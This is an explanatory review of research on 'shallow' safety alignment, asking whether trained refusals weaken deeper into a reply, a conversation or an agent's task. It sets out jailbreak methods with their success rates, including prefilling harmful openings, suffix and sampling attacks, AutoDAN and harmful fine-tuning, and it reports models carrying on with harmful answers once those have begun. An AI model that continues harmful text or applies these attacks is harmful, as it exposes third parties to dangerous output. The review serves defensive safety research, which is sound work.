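# Does trained safety behavior weaken further into a reply, a conversation or an agent's task?

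## Where safety training gives feedback, and how distance from it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes all the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. In a chat, the context consists of turns, which alternate between the user's messages and the model's replies. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step of a task, the model writes an output, usually a request to run a tool, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. One user request can set off hundreds of steps.

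Developers fine-tune these models to refuse or redirect harmful requests and to respect limits on their actions. This safety training works best on the case it targets most directly, a plainly harmful request at the start of a chat. The trained behavior may not hold hundreds of tokens into a reply, dozens of turns into a conversation or hundreds of steps into a task. One explanation for failures at these later points, the sparse-supervision hypothesis, is that training gave the model little or no feedback there. Judging this hypothesis requires knowing something about where training gives feedback.

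### How training teaches refusal

Before fine-tuning, a model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this with example replies. For a request x and an example reply y, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which adds up, over every token of the reply, how improbable the model π found that token given the ones before it. If the examples answer harmful requests with refusals, refusals become likelier. Every token contributes a gradient, a set of small adjustments to the model's weights, but a token in the middle of a refusal only teaches the model how to carry on refusing. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that alignment changes the first few tokens of a reply most, partly because training examples hardly ever begin harmfully and then turn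 back.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons instead. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers try to draw harmful text out of a chat model. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Those choices were used to train a preference model, a second network that gives more harmful replies lower scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model so that its replies scored higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a preference model. It directly trains the chat model to raise the probability of a chosen reply relative to a rejected reply to the same prompt, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline.

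In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on replies it writes itself, often as a single score for the whole reply. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such method. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and each reply's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean score. Every token in a reply receives that reply's advantage. If all the replies score the same, the advantage is zero and the group produces no gradient, so a model that already refuses a request every time, and earns the same score every time, learns nothing more from that request.

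Newer training recipes spread feedback more evenly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes specialized teacher models that correct a student model at each token of the student's own output, over generations of up to 192,000 tokens. The report calls this a "dense token-level learning signal". But the teachers correct the student only in situations that its own outputs lead to.

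### Where the public safety examples lie

The leading laboratories do not publish the safety training data behind their current models, so researchers who call supervision dense in one place and sparse in another are usually inferring this from open datasets or from the finished model's behavior. The open datasets are not all structured the same way.

The oldest large multi-turn safety dataset is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its core set has 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, with about four from a typical conversation. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked as more harmful, so the later comparisons often follow a history of bad replies by the model. The conversations are short, though. Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns and saw mostly one to four. The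 last batch of HH-RLHF, 22,000 comparisons made with the newest models, contained no red-teaming. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's next major paper on the subject, also used conversations with several human turns and a preference label at each turn.

Papers often claim the opposite. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) says that most safety procedures train on short, single-prompt examples, and cites Bai and colleagues (2022). Bai was the first author of both Anthropic papers, and neither describes training of that kind.

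It fits the later open recipes much better. *Tulu 3* (2024), also from the Allen Institute, draws its safety prompts from CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper behind WildGuardMix, reports 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompt–response pairs in the training set, so no item goes beyond one exchange. *Olmo 3* reuses the Tülu safety prompts. The three collections add up to the following totals at each stage.

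| Recipe and stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3, DPO (full pool) | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think, RL | no safety category | 104,869 | – |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
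| Olmo 3 Instruct, RL | no safety category | 171,950 | – |

These figures count prompts, not tokens, and they probably overstate the safety signal in the DPO rows. For Olmo 3 Think, the chosen reply always comes from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. Both models may have refused a harmful prompt, so the pair may not contrast a safe reply with an unsafe one.

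In Olmo 3, the reasoning models write their longest outputs during reinforcement learning, more than 10,000 tokens on average, and these outputs get almost no feedback about harm. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Think partly offset this, because their safety replies include a reasoning passage generated by DeepSeek R1, which puts the final answer some distance into the output. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, note that the reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2, the preceding model, also add no safety data.

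In tests of single requests, SFT produces most of the safety improvement. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The Instruct model did so 3.0% of the time after SFT, more often after DPO, and 3.9% of the time at the end of training. On its developers' own safety tests, Tülu 3's 8B model similarly fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end. Olmo 3's in-house scores move less regularly, so safety does not always decline after SFT. But later training can evidently weaken safety even in the first turn, where safety training examples are most common.

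These recipes include plenty of multi-turn and tool-use data, but little of it is about safety. The DPO set for Olmo 3 Instruct includes 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, in which the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last turn. The developers built them by extending Tülu 3's preference prompts, so a few may involve harmful requests, but the aim was general usability. The SFT set has 227,579 tool-use examples, including some in which the model refuses because it lacks information or a suitable tool. NVIDIA's mixtures are even more lopsided. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists 2,000 safety samples and 400,000 for tool calling, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has 4,000 safety samples and 822,000 for conversational tool use.

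Other datasets have begun to fill the gap. AgentAlign, a public dataset of 18,749 examples, pairs harmful agent requests with refusals and also includes ordinary tool-use runs. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes 28,705 safety trajectories. Each was made by inserting a risk into the user's query, the tool's description, the call or the result of a harmless tool-use run, and then writing the safe decision. One teacher model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in tool results. In this training, the user makes a harmless request that requires reading a record, the record contains an instruction to misuse another tool, and a program checks whether the agent made the forbidden call.

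The most explicit account of late-turn training is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight developer Reflection. Safety makes up 1.6% of the SFT data for Beam's safety teacher. This data includes single-turn and multi-turn conversations, and only the last turn of each is a training target. Reflection can therefore include conversations whose earlier turns already broke the rules and teach the model to recover. So at least one recent model has had direct feedback on what to do after a failure, and anyone who attributes a model's late-turn failure to missing examples has to show that its training lacked them.

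### A description and an explanation

"Safety training is shallow" can be a descriptive claim, that a model behaves less safely at greater depth (in tokens, turns or steps), or a causal claim, that it does so because training signal was sparse at that depth. Testing the descriptive claim requires only measurements at several depths, and the claim can be false. For example, *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the safety rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose with depth on two benchmarks.

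A late failure alone does not establish the causal claim, because it could also come from the length of the context, from earlier bad replies that the model imitates, from a user who has had time to find a weak spot, or from an instruction that has lost its influence among thousands of other tokens. The cleanest test adds safety examples at one depth, leaves the rest of training unchanged, and checks whether behavior improves more at that depth than elsewhere. Counting the training examples at each depth cannot replace this test, because models generalize and may behave safely at a depth with no examples or unsafely at one with many.

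Chang and colleagues took models with one billion parameters from 75 separate pretraining runs and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. Copies from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreak prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data. Using other public safety datasets during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left that gap about the same size. These results suggest that a model's weak spots are hard to predict from the contents of its safety data. However, the experiment compared failures across prompts, not across depths in a reply, conversation or task, and nobody has repeated it on a large model.

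### Three rates that can disagree

Studies of depth report failures in different ways, and the same behavior can look stable or alarming depending on the choice.

The per-turn safe rate is the share of all replies at a given turn that are safe, whatever happened earlier. Salmani and Lewis use this measure, continuing conversations after an unsafe reply and counting the later replies. (Their "depth" numbers the messages of both sides, so depth 101 is the assistant's 51st reply.) The first-failure rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance of failing at a given turn or step among runs that have not failed yet. Cumulative failure is the share of runs with at least one failure up to a given point. It is the natural measure for attacks, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training for multi-turn safety, counts an attack as successful if it succeeds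 at any turn.

If hₖ is the first-failure rate at step k, cumulative failure after n steps is

F(n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

If an agent has a 2% chance of failing at every step, its chance of getting through 50 steps without a failure is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so its cumulative failure rate is about 64%. The agent is as reliable at step 50 as at step 1, but it has had more chances to fail. Cumulative failure can only rise or stay level with depth, even for an agent that becomes safer as it works.

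The per-turn safe rate avoids this problem but has another, because it depends on what happens after a failure. The last two columns below apply it to the same 2% agent, scoring each step as a reply. In one, the step after a failure has the usual 2% risk of failing. In the other, a run stays unsafe after its first failure.

| Step | First-failure rate | Cumulative failure | Per-turn safe rate, isolated failures | Per-turn safe rate, lasting failures |
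|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 98% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 2% | 18.3% | 98% | 81.7% |
| 25 | 2% | 39.7% | 98% | 60.3% |
| 50 | 2% | 63.6% | 98% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 2% | 86.7% | 98% | 13.3% |

The safe rate in the last column falls steadily even though the chance of a first failure stays constant. A falling per-turn safe rate may therefore mean that models fail more easily later on, or only that they seldom recover after a first failure. The first-failure rate can distinguish the two, but estimating it at late steps requires many runs or pooling neighboring steps. Of 100 runs of the 2% agent, about 37 reach step 50 without a failure, and fewer than one of those would be expected to fail at that step.

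### How the scales nest

Tokens, turns and steps are not independent. *Olmo 3* distinguishes multi-turn data, with several user messages, from multi-step data, with several tool interactions for one message, and a single session can be both. A late step is also far into the context because earlier tool results add tokens, so an agent that goes wrong at step 80 may be failing because of the number of steps or because of the 100,000 tokens before it. A late turn is also far into the context, but it begins a new reply. If safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply, the model has a new chance to refuse at the start of its reply at turn 40.

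So shallow safety behavior within a reply does not by itself predict weakness late in a conversation. The fortieth turn must also differ from the first in some way, such as missing training examples, a longer context or a bad precedent earlier in the conversation. The token scale is the easiest to study alone because an experimenter can use one request and one reply, and vary how far into a harmful answer the model starts while keeping the number of turns and steps fixed.

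## Models made to continue a harmful reply

A prefill is text that someone places at the start of a model's reply. The model continues from this text as if it had written it. An experimenter can prefill the first k tokens of a harmful answer to test whether the model still refuses at depth k.

### What alignment changed in Llama 2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues started from the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse. They had a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that no longer refused, write a harmful answer to each. They then fed the answers to two pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model straight from pretraining (Llama-2-7B or Gemma-7B) and the aligned chat model that its developer had made from it. At every position k they measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token,

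D = Σᵥ π_aligned(v) log [π_aligned(v) / π_base(v)],

where v runs over the vocabulary and both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. A divergence of zero means that the two models predict exactly the same thing. In both pairs the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

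These early refusals nearly always began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" for 96.7%. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 requests from another benchmark, AdvBench, and found that every refusal began with the token "I".

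Qi and colleagues then tested whether starting a reply with a refusal would make even a base model safe. They prefilled the base models' replies with a few words of refusal, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge the outputs. The table gives the share judged harmful.

| Opening given to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
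| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The aligned versions, with no prefill, scored 0% and 2.1%. So opening the reply with five words of refusal made a base model almost as safe as alignment training did. Base models' training data contains many refusals, and they can continue one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that they tend to continue whichever kind of reply has begun, whether a refusal or a harmful answer. Newer models also follow their openings. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B wrote an explicit decision before each reply. Forcing that decision to be "refuse" made every reply safe, even before any further training.

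An aligned model is more likely to produce harmful output when its reply is made to start with a harmful answer. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered the HEx-PHI requests. With five tokens of a harmful answer in place, its attack success rate (the share of test cases that end in harmful output) was 42.1%. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came within the first five tokens. The base model produced harmful output in 68.6% of cases without a prefill.

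Fine-tuning results also suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and changed its predictions most at the start of the reply. Qi and colleagues then wrote a training objective that strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalized changes to later ones. This preserved most of the model's refusals. After full fine-tuning on the same harmful pairs, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this objective and 88.9% with the standard one. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%.

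### Training on recovery examples

A harmful answer h to a request x has the probability

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(the rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first factor, until the first harmful token is impossible. The second factor can stay at 1, which means the model would still complete the harmful answer if it ever got past that token. Reinforcement learning does not correct this if the model never writes a harmful beginning.

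Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second factor with recovery examples, in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained the model to produce r after the first k tokens of h. In half the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half they drew k uniformly from 1 to 100. These texts read strangely because the harmful answer breaks off mid-instruction and an apology follows.

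The original training pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat was not public, so the team applied this training to the finished model. To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with answers it had given before this training. The table compares attack success rates before and after the training. The suffix attack adds an optimized string of characters to the request. The sampling attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that software uses to pick tokens from the model's probabilities.

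| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix attack, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix attack, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling attack, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling attack, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

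The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. Usefulness declined only slightly. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

This comes close to a clean test of the sparse-supervision hypothesis. The researchers added safety examples at depths of 1 to 100 tokens, and the model became much safer at depths of 5 to 40. However, the comparison model received no additional training, and half of the added safety examples were ordinary refusals. Those refusals may account for some of the improvement against suffix attacks. They are less likely to explain the prefill results, since the original model already refused almost perfectly from the first token but still complied after a five-token prefill.

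After recovery training, suffix attacks still succeeded almost one time in five. Fine-tuning on harmful data could also still undo the model's refusals, though in several cases less completely than before.

Training on recovery examples may not be the only way to extend safety behavior further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that presents training in stages. The paper measures how much lower each token's log-probability in an unsafe reply is under the aligned model than under the unaligned one. At positions 20 to 100, ordinary training lowered it by 3.3 on average and staged training by 9.0. In natural logarithms, that makes an unsafe token about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. Even ordinary training therefore has some effect this far into a reply, and the size of the effect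 apparently depends on the order of training as well as on where the examples lie.

### Prefills of hundreds and thousands of tokens

All of Qi and colleagues' prefill tests stayed within the depths they had trained on. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefills in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They needed long harmful answers, which well-aligned models rarely write, so they trained a GPT model to produce them. Its answers to four sets of harmful requests averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers made other models continue from the first d tokens of these answers and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

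On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, fell more slowly as the prefill grew but was below 25% at 100 tokens. These figures look worse than Qi and colleagues' partly because the measures differ. Zhang and colleagues' keyword test doesn't count vague or useless text as a refusal, but GPT-4, the judge in Qi and colleagues' study, might well have rated the same text harmless.

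Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues. After 100 tokens of a harmful reply, it refused about 90% of the time. After 500 tokens, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary Gemma 2 almost never refused. If the recovery training followed the original recipe, its longest example had 100 harmful tokens, so the training carried over only partly to five times that depth. This is roughly what one would expect if behavior depends partly on nearby training signal.

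The added behavior was also easily lost. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless instructions for 50 steps cut its refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. The training did not help Gemma against AutoDAN, a method that rewrites harmful prompts automatically. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the ordinary one. The training did make Llama 2 more robust, but the model then also refused more harmless requests.

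### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence that a model far into a harmful answer still recognizes that the text is harmful, so a loss of that recognition probably doesn't explain these failures.

Chat software marks the start of each model reply with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. Zhang and colleagues paused models partway through a harmful answer, inserted the header again, and let them write up to 20 more tokens. The models often then refused, although nobody had trained them to do this. With Claude Sonnet 4, inserting the header raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

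They also built a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They trained it on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, inserting the header every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each reply and recording the activations there. On held-out conversations, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless with more than 99.5% accuracy. It still detected nearly all harmful prefills at 2,500 tokens, five times the greatest depth in its training data. Probes trained on the last ordinary token of the reply did consistently worse.

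After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B and its variants refused or stopped in the following shares of cases.

| Defense | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probe at the inserted header | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

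The probe is a classifier trained on labeled examples, so it can pick up information that the model itself never acts on. It also has much more evidence of harm in 500 tokens of harmful text than in a short request. The probe worked almost perfectly on a version of DeepSeek-R1, but inserting the header produced fewer refusals there than in better-aligned models. In the better-aligned models, inserting the header turned the model's own continuation into a refusal, which shows that the information can change behavior.

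This is consistent with a narrower form of the sparse-supervision hypothesis. Further into a reply, models do not seem to need more training to recognize harm, but the link between recognizing harm and refusing weakens. The header recreates the position where safety training has most often produced refusals, which would explain why it restores that link.

However, the result weakens the practical case for recovery examples. At 500 tokens, a defense added while the model runs, with no change to its weights, did better than training at depth. It also lasted longer. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still stopped more than 99% of answers with 100-token harmful prefills. But this kind of defense lets some harmful tokens out before it acts, and it works only where the operator controls the software, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove it.

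### Newer models, and the withdrawal of prefilling

Open-weight models remained vulnerable in 2026. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 of them from six providers on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It used 23 kinds of reply opening, with five versions of each. For most of the large recent models, at least one of these 115 openings succeeded on nearly every request. Larger models within a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

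These figures reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve, since they count a request as a success if any one of 115 attempts works. Repetition alone can produce harmful answers. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one for 83% of requests when the researchers asked 115 times without any prefill. The results for single types of opening are better evidence of how far into a reply safety training holds. A general phrase of agreement, which names nothing in the request, succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average across six recent model configurations, even with five versions to choose from. Openings with more harmful detail succeeded much more often. For these models, getting past the "I" that starts a typical refusal is often not enough to produce a harmful answer, contrary to what the early work on "Sure, here is" might suggest.

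Some of the newer reasoning models also resisted better. When Struppek and colleagues placed their openings in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, at least one attempt succeeded on only 25% of requests. When they left the reasoning empty and placed the openings in the final answer, this rose to 99% or more. How deep a model's safety training appears can therefore depend on which part of its output the experimenter controls.

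Developers of closed models can also remove the option to prefill a reply. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, once recommended prefilling to enforce formats such as JSON, skip introductory remarks and keep a character consistent in role-play. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, does not support prefilling. The entry gives no reason. At least one later model, Claude Opus 4.7, has the same restriction. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post on a Databricks forum, the developer cormierjohn quoted an error from that model requiring the conversation to end with a user message.

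Some later Claude models also reject changes to the conversation around a passage of the model's reasoning. Anthropic does explain this restriction, saying that such edits are a common technique for illicit distillation (the unauthorized use of one model's outputs to train another), a concern unrelated to harmful replies.

Withdrawing prefills blocks an attack, but it doesn't make a model better at stopping a harmful reply once it has begun. It also makes that ability harder to study from outside Anthropic. The Claude Sonnet 4 figures describe a model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement in June 2026, and outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment through the ordinary interface of models that no longer accept prefills. Anthropic could still run such tests internally. Prefilling will remain possible with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model chooses how its reply begins.

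### How far a forced opening resembles ordinary use

In ordinary use, an aligned model seldom begins a harmful answer. A prefill test measures how often a model continues such an answer once it has begun, not how often it begins one. The number of harmful answers a model completes depends on both rates. Suppose one model begins a harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 harmful requests and always continues, while another begins one to 1 in 1,000 and continues 10% of the time. The first model does far worse in a prefill test but completes only a tenth as many harmful answers in ordinary use.

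The sampling attack in Qi and colleagues' experiments is closer to ordinary use than forcing an opening, because the model picks every token of its reply. Unusual sampling settings make the model more likely to stray from its standard refusal, and when the original Llama-2-7B-Chat did so, it often went on to give a harmful answer. Recovery training cut the attack's success rate on HEx-PHI from 54.9% to 11.3%. How far safety training reaches into a reply therefore matters even when the opening isn't forced, although an attacker still has to choose the settings and try repeatedly.

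Zhang and colleagues also tested the probe on harmful answers that the model wrote entirely by itself. They ran four prompt-based attacks on Gemma 2 9B and checked the probe every 25 tokens, and the attacks' average success rate fell from over 50% to 2%. The signal of harm is therefore present in the model's own harmful answers as well as in text taken from another model.

Text that a model did not write may still affect how it responds. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examined this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. The study kept the questions on which a model's answer was stable and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. It then recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether, when asked afterwards, the model identified some of the text as not its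 own. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they were, and never misidentified its own text as inserted.

Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the inserted text was about the first 25 words of an answer, the closest match to an ordinary prefill, Claude Opus 4.5 went along with it but later identified it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without identifying the insertion. A mismatch in style mainly made models more likely to disown the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly made them more likely to change course. A model that stops following a harmful prefill may therefore be reacting to the content without suspecting that someone else wrote it.

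When a model refuses to continue a harmful reply, it is hard to tell whether it is rejecting the harm or rejecting text it didn't write. In transcripts where earlier turns described the model misbehaving, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned those turns 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts of real misbehavior by the model, so they could not tell how often it would disown that too. If a recent model refuses partly because the text doesn't look like its own, a prefill test will overstate how well it recovers from a harmful answer it began itself. This problem is probably smaller for Llama 2 and Gemma, which mostly continued whatever text they were given.

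## Why training changes the first tokens most

Recovery examples make a model safer further into a reply, so ordinary safety training must leave a gap there. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a reply as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with given probabilities. In this framework, training should produce a model that stays in the refusal state once it gets there. Young (2026) points out in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that this describes shallow safety behavior but doesn't explain why training produces it. Young explains it with a proof about reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues make a different argument, about SFT and DPO.

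### Harm information and the harm horizon

Young assumes that some function gives every complete reply y a harm score between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

λ E[Harm(y)] + KL(π ‖ π_base),

which is the average harm of the replies that the model π writes, multiplied by a weight λ, plus the model's divergence from its base model. The divergence term is standard in RLHF and helps the model keep its abilities.

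Suppose the model has written t tokens of a reply. Let hₜ be the average harm score of all the ways it might finish. Before the first token, h₀ is the model's average harm on this request. After the last token, h is simply the score of the finished reply. A token can raise or lower the expected harm, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero:

E[hₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁] = hₜ₋₁.

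If they didn't, hₜ₋₁ would not have been the right average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change,

Iₜ = E[(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)²].

Changes in expected harm at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information Iₜ, summed over all positions, equals the variance of the harm score. Iₜ therefore measures how much of the uncertainty about harm the token at position t resolves.

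The next step connects this to training. Let sₜ = ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the direction in which to move the weights to make token yₜ likelier. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions, and that position t contributes

Gₜ = E[Cov(hₜ, sₜ)].

The covariance is taken over the tokens the model might write at position t, given the ones before. If some lead to more expected harm than others, training shifts probability toward the safer ones. If all lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero.

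The harm horizon is the smallest position k such that the first k tokens always determine the harm score. Beyond it, hₜ stops changing, so Iₜ and Gₜ are both zero, which is Young's zero-gradient theorem. A companion theorem covers cases where Iₜ is above zero. There, Gₜ is at most proportional to √Iₜ, so a token that settles little of the harm gets only a weak gradient.

This also holds for methods like the one in *Olmo 3*, which give every token the advantage of the whole reply. Training on a single harmful reply pushes down the probability of all its tokens, including the late ones. But beyond the horizon, any other token would have received the same score and the same push, so over many samples these pushes cancel except for noise.

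### A reply of two tokens

Take a reply with just two tokens. The first either refuses or complies, and the model complies with probability 0.2. Refusals are never harmful. After the model complies, the second token makes the reply harmful half the time. Expected harm starts at 0.1, and the first token moves it to 0.5 or 0, so

I₁ = 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.04.

In the fifth of replies that comply, the second token then moves expected harm from 0.5 to 0 or 1, so

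I₂ = 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05.

The harm score is 1 in a tenth of replies and 0 in the rest, so its total variance is 0.09. The second token accounts for slightly more of that variance than the first. Suppose training cuts compliance to 0.01 and leaves the second token unchanged.

| Compliance | Harmful replies | I₁ | I₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The second token now carries a twentieth of its earlier harm information, although a reply that complies is as likely as ever to end in harm. Training the model to refuse at the first token has left little signal for training the second. The first token's harm information has fallen almost as far, but the model has already learned to refuse there. It has learned nothing about the second token, so if a prefill supplied a compliant first token, the reply would still end in harm half the time.

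Limited sampling makes this worse, because a group of replies with equal scores gives no gradient. If the model writes eight replies to a prompt, the chance that at least one is harmful is 57% when 10% of its replies are harmful, and 4% when 0.5% are.

The example assumes that the first token improves before the second. This is plausible when SFT comes before reinforcement learning, because SFT on ordinary refusals never trains the model on a reply that has begun to comply.

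### Where Young's proof is weaker

Young also derives that, for small λ, the KL divergence between the trained model and its base model at position t is at most proportional to λ²Iₜ. If the first few tokens determine most of the harm, this matches the curves that Qi and colleagues measured.

But safety training is not a small change, and a large λ gives a very different answer in the two-token example. The distribution that minimizes Young's objective is proportional to π_base(y) × e^(−λ Harm(y)). With λ = 5, this multiplies the probability of a harmful reply by 0.007, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Compliance falls only from 20% to 11%, while the chance that a compliant reply turns harmful falls from 50% to 0.7%. The ideal model still begins to comply fairly often but nearly always turns back, because changing the token that causes the harm and leaving harmless compliance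 alone reduces harm with the smallest increase in the divergence term.

So the objective favors positions where harm is still undecided, rather than early tokens as such. It produces shallow behavior only if the opening determines whether the reply is harmful, or if training never gets near the optimum. Young states the first condition, but an opening rarely determines this completely. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, a general phrase of agreement led recent models to a harmful answer less than a fifth of the time.

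Young's main result on divergence treats each position as if it had its own parameters, but a language model uses the same weights at every position, so learning to refuse at token 1 can change its predictions at token 100. Young shows in an appendix that any such change beyond the horizon has zero covariance with expected harm. This follows almost from the definition, since expected harm is constant there and a constant has zero covariance with anything. The result doesn't rule out that the change would help after a forced harmful opening.

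Young nevertheless predicts that an aligned model will be about as unlikely as its base model to recover from harmful text, but reports no experiment. There is some evidence against this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, where even ordinary training made the tokens of unsafe replies much less likely at positions 20 to 100. One possible reason is that preference training can use replies the model would never write. The zero-gradient theorem concerns the model's own replies, whereas DPO on a fixed pair lowers the probability of every token in the rejected reply. Young includes DPO in the analysis, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover DPO on fixed pairs.

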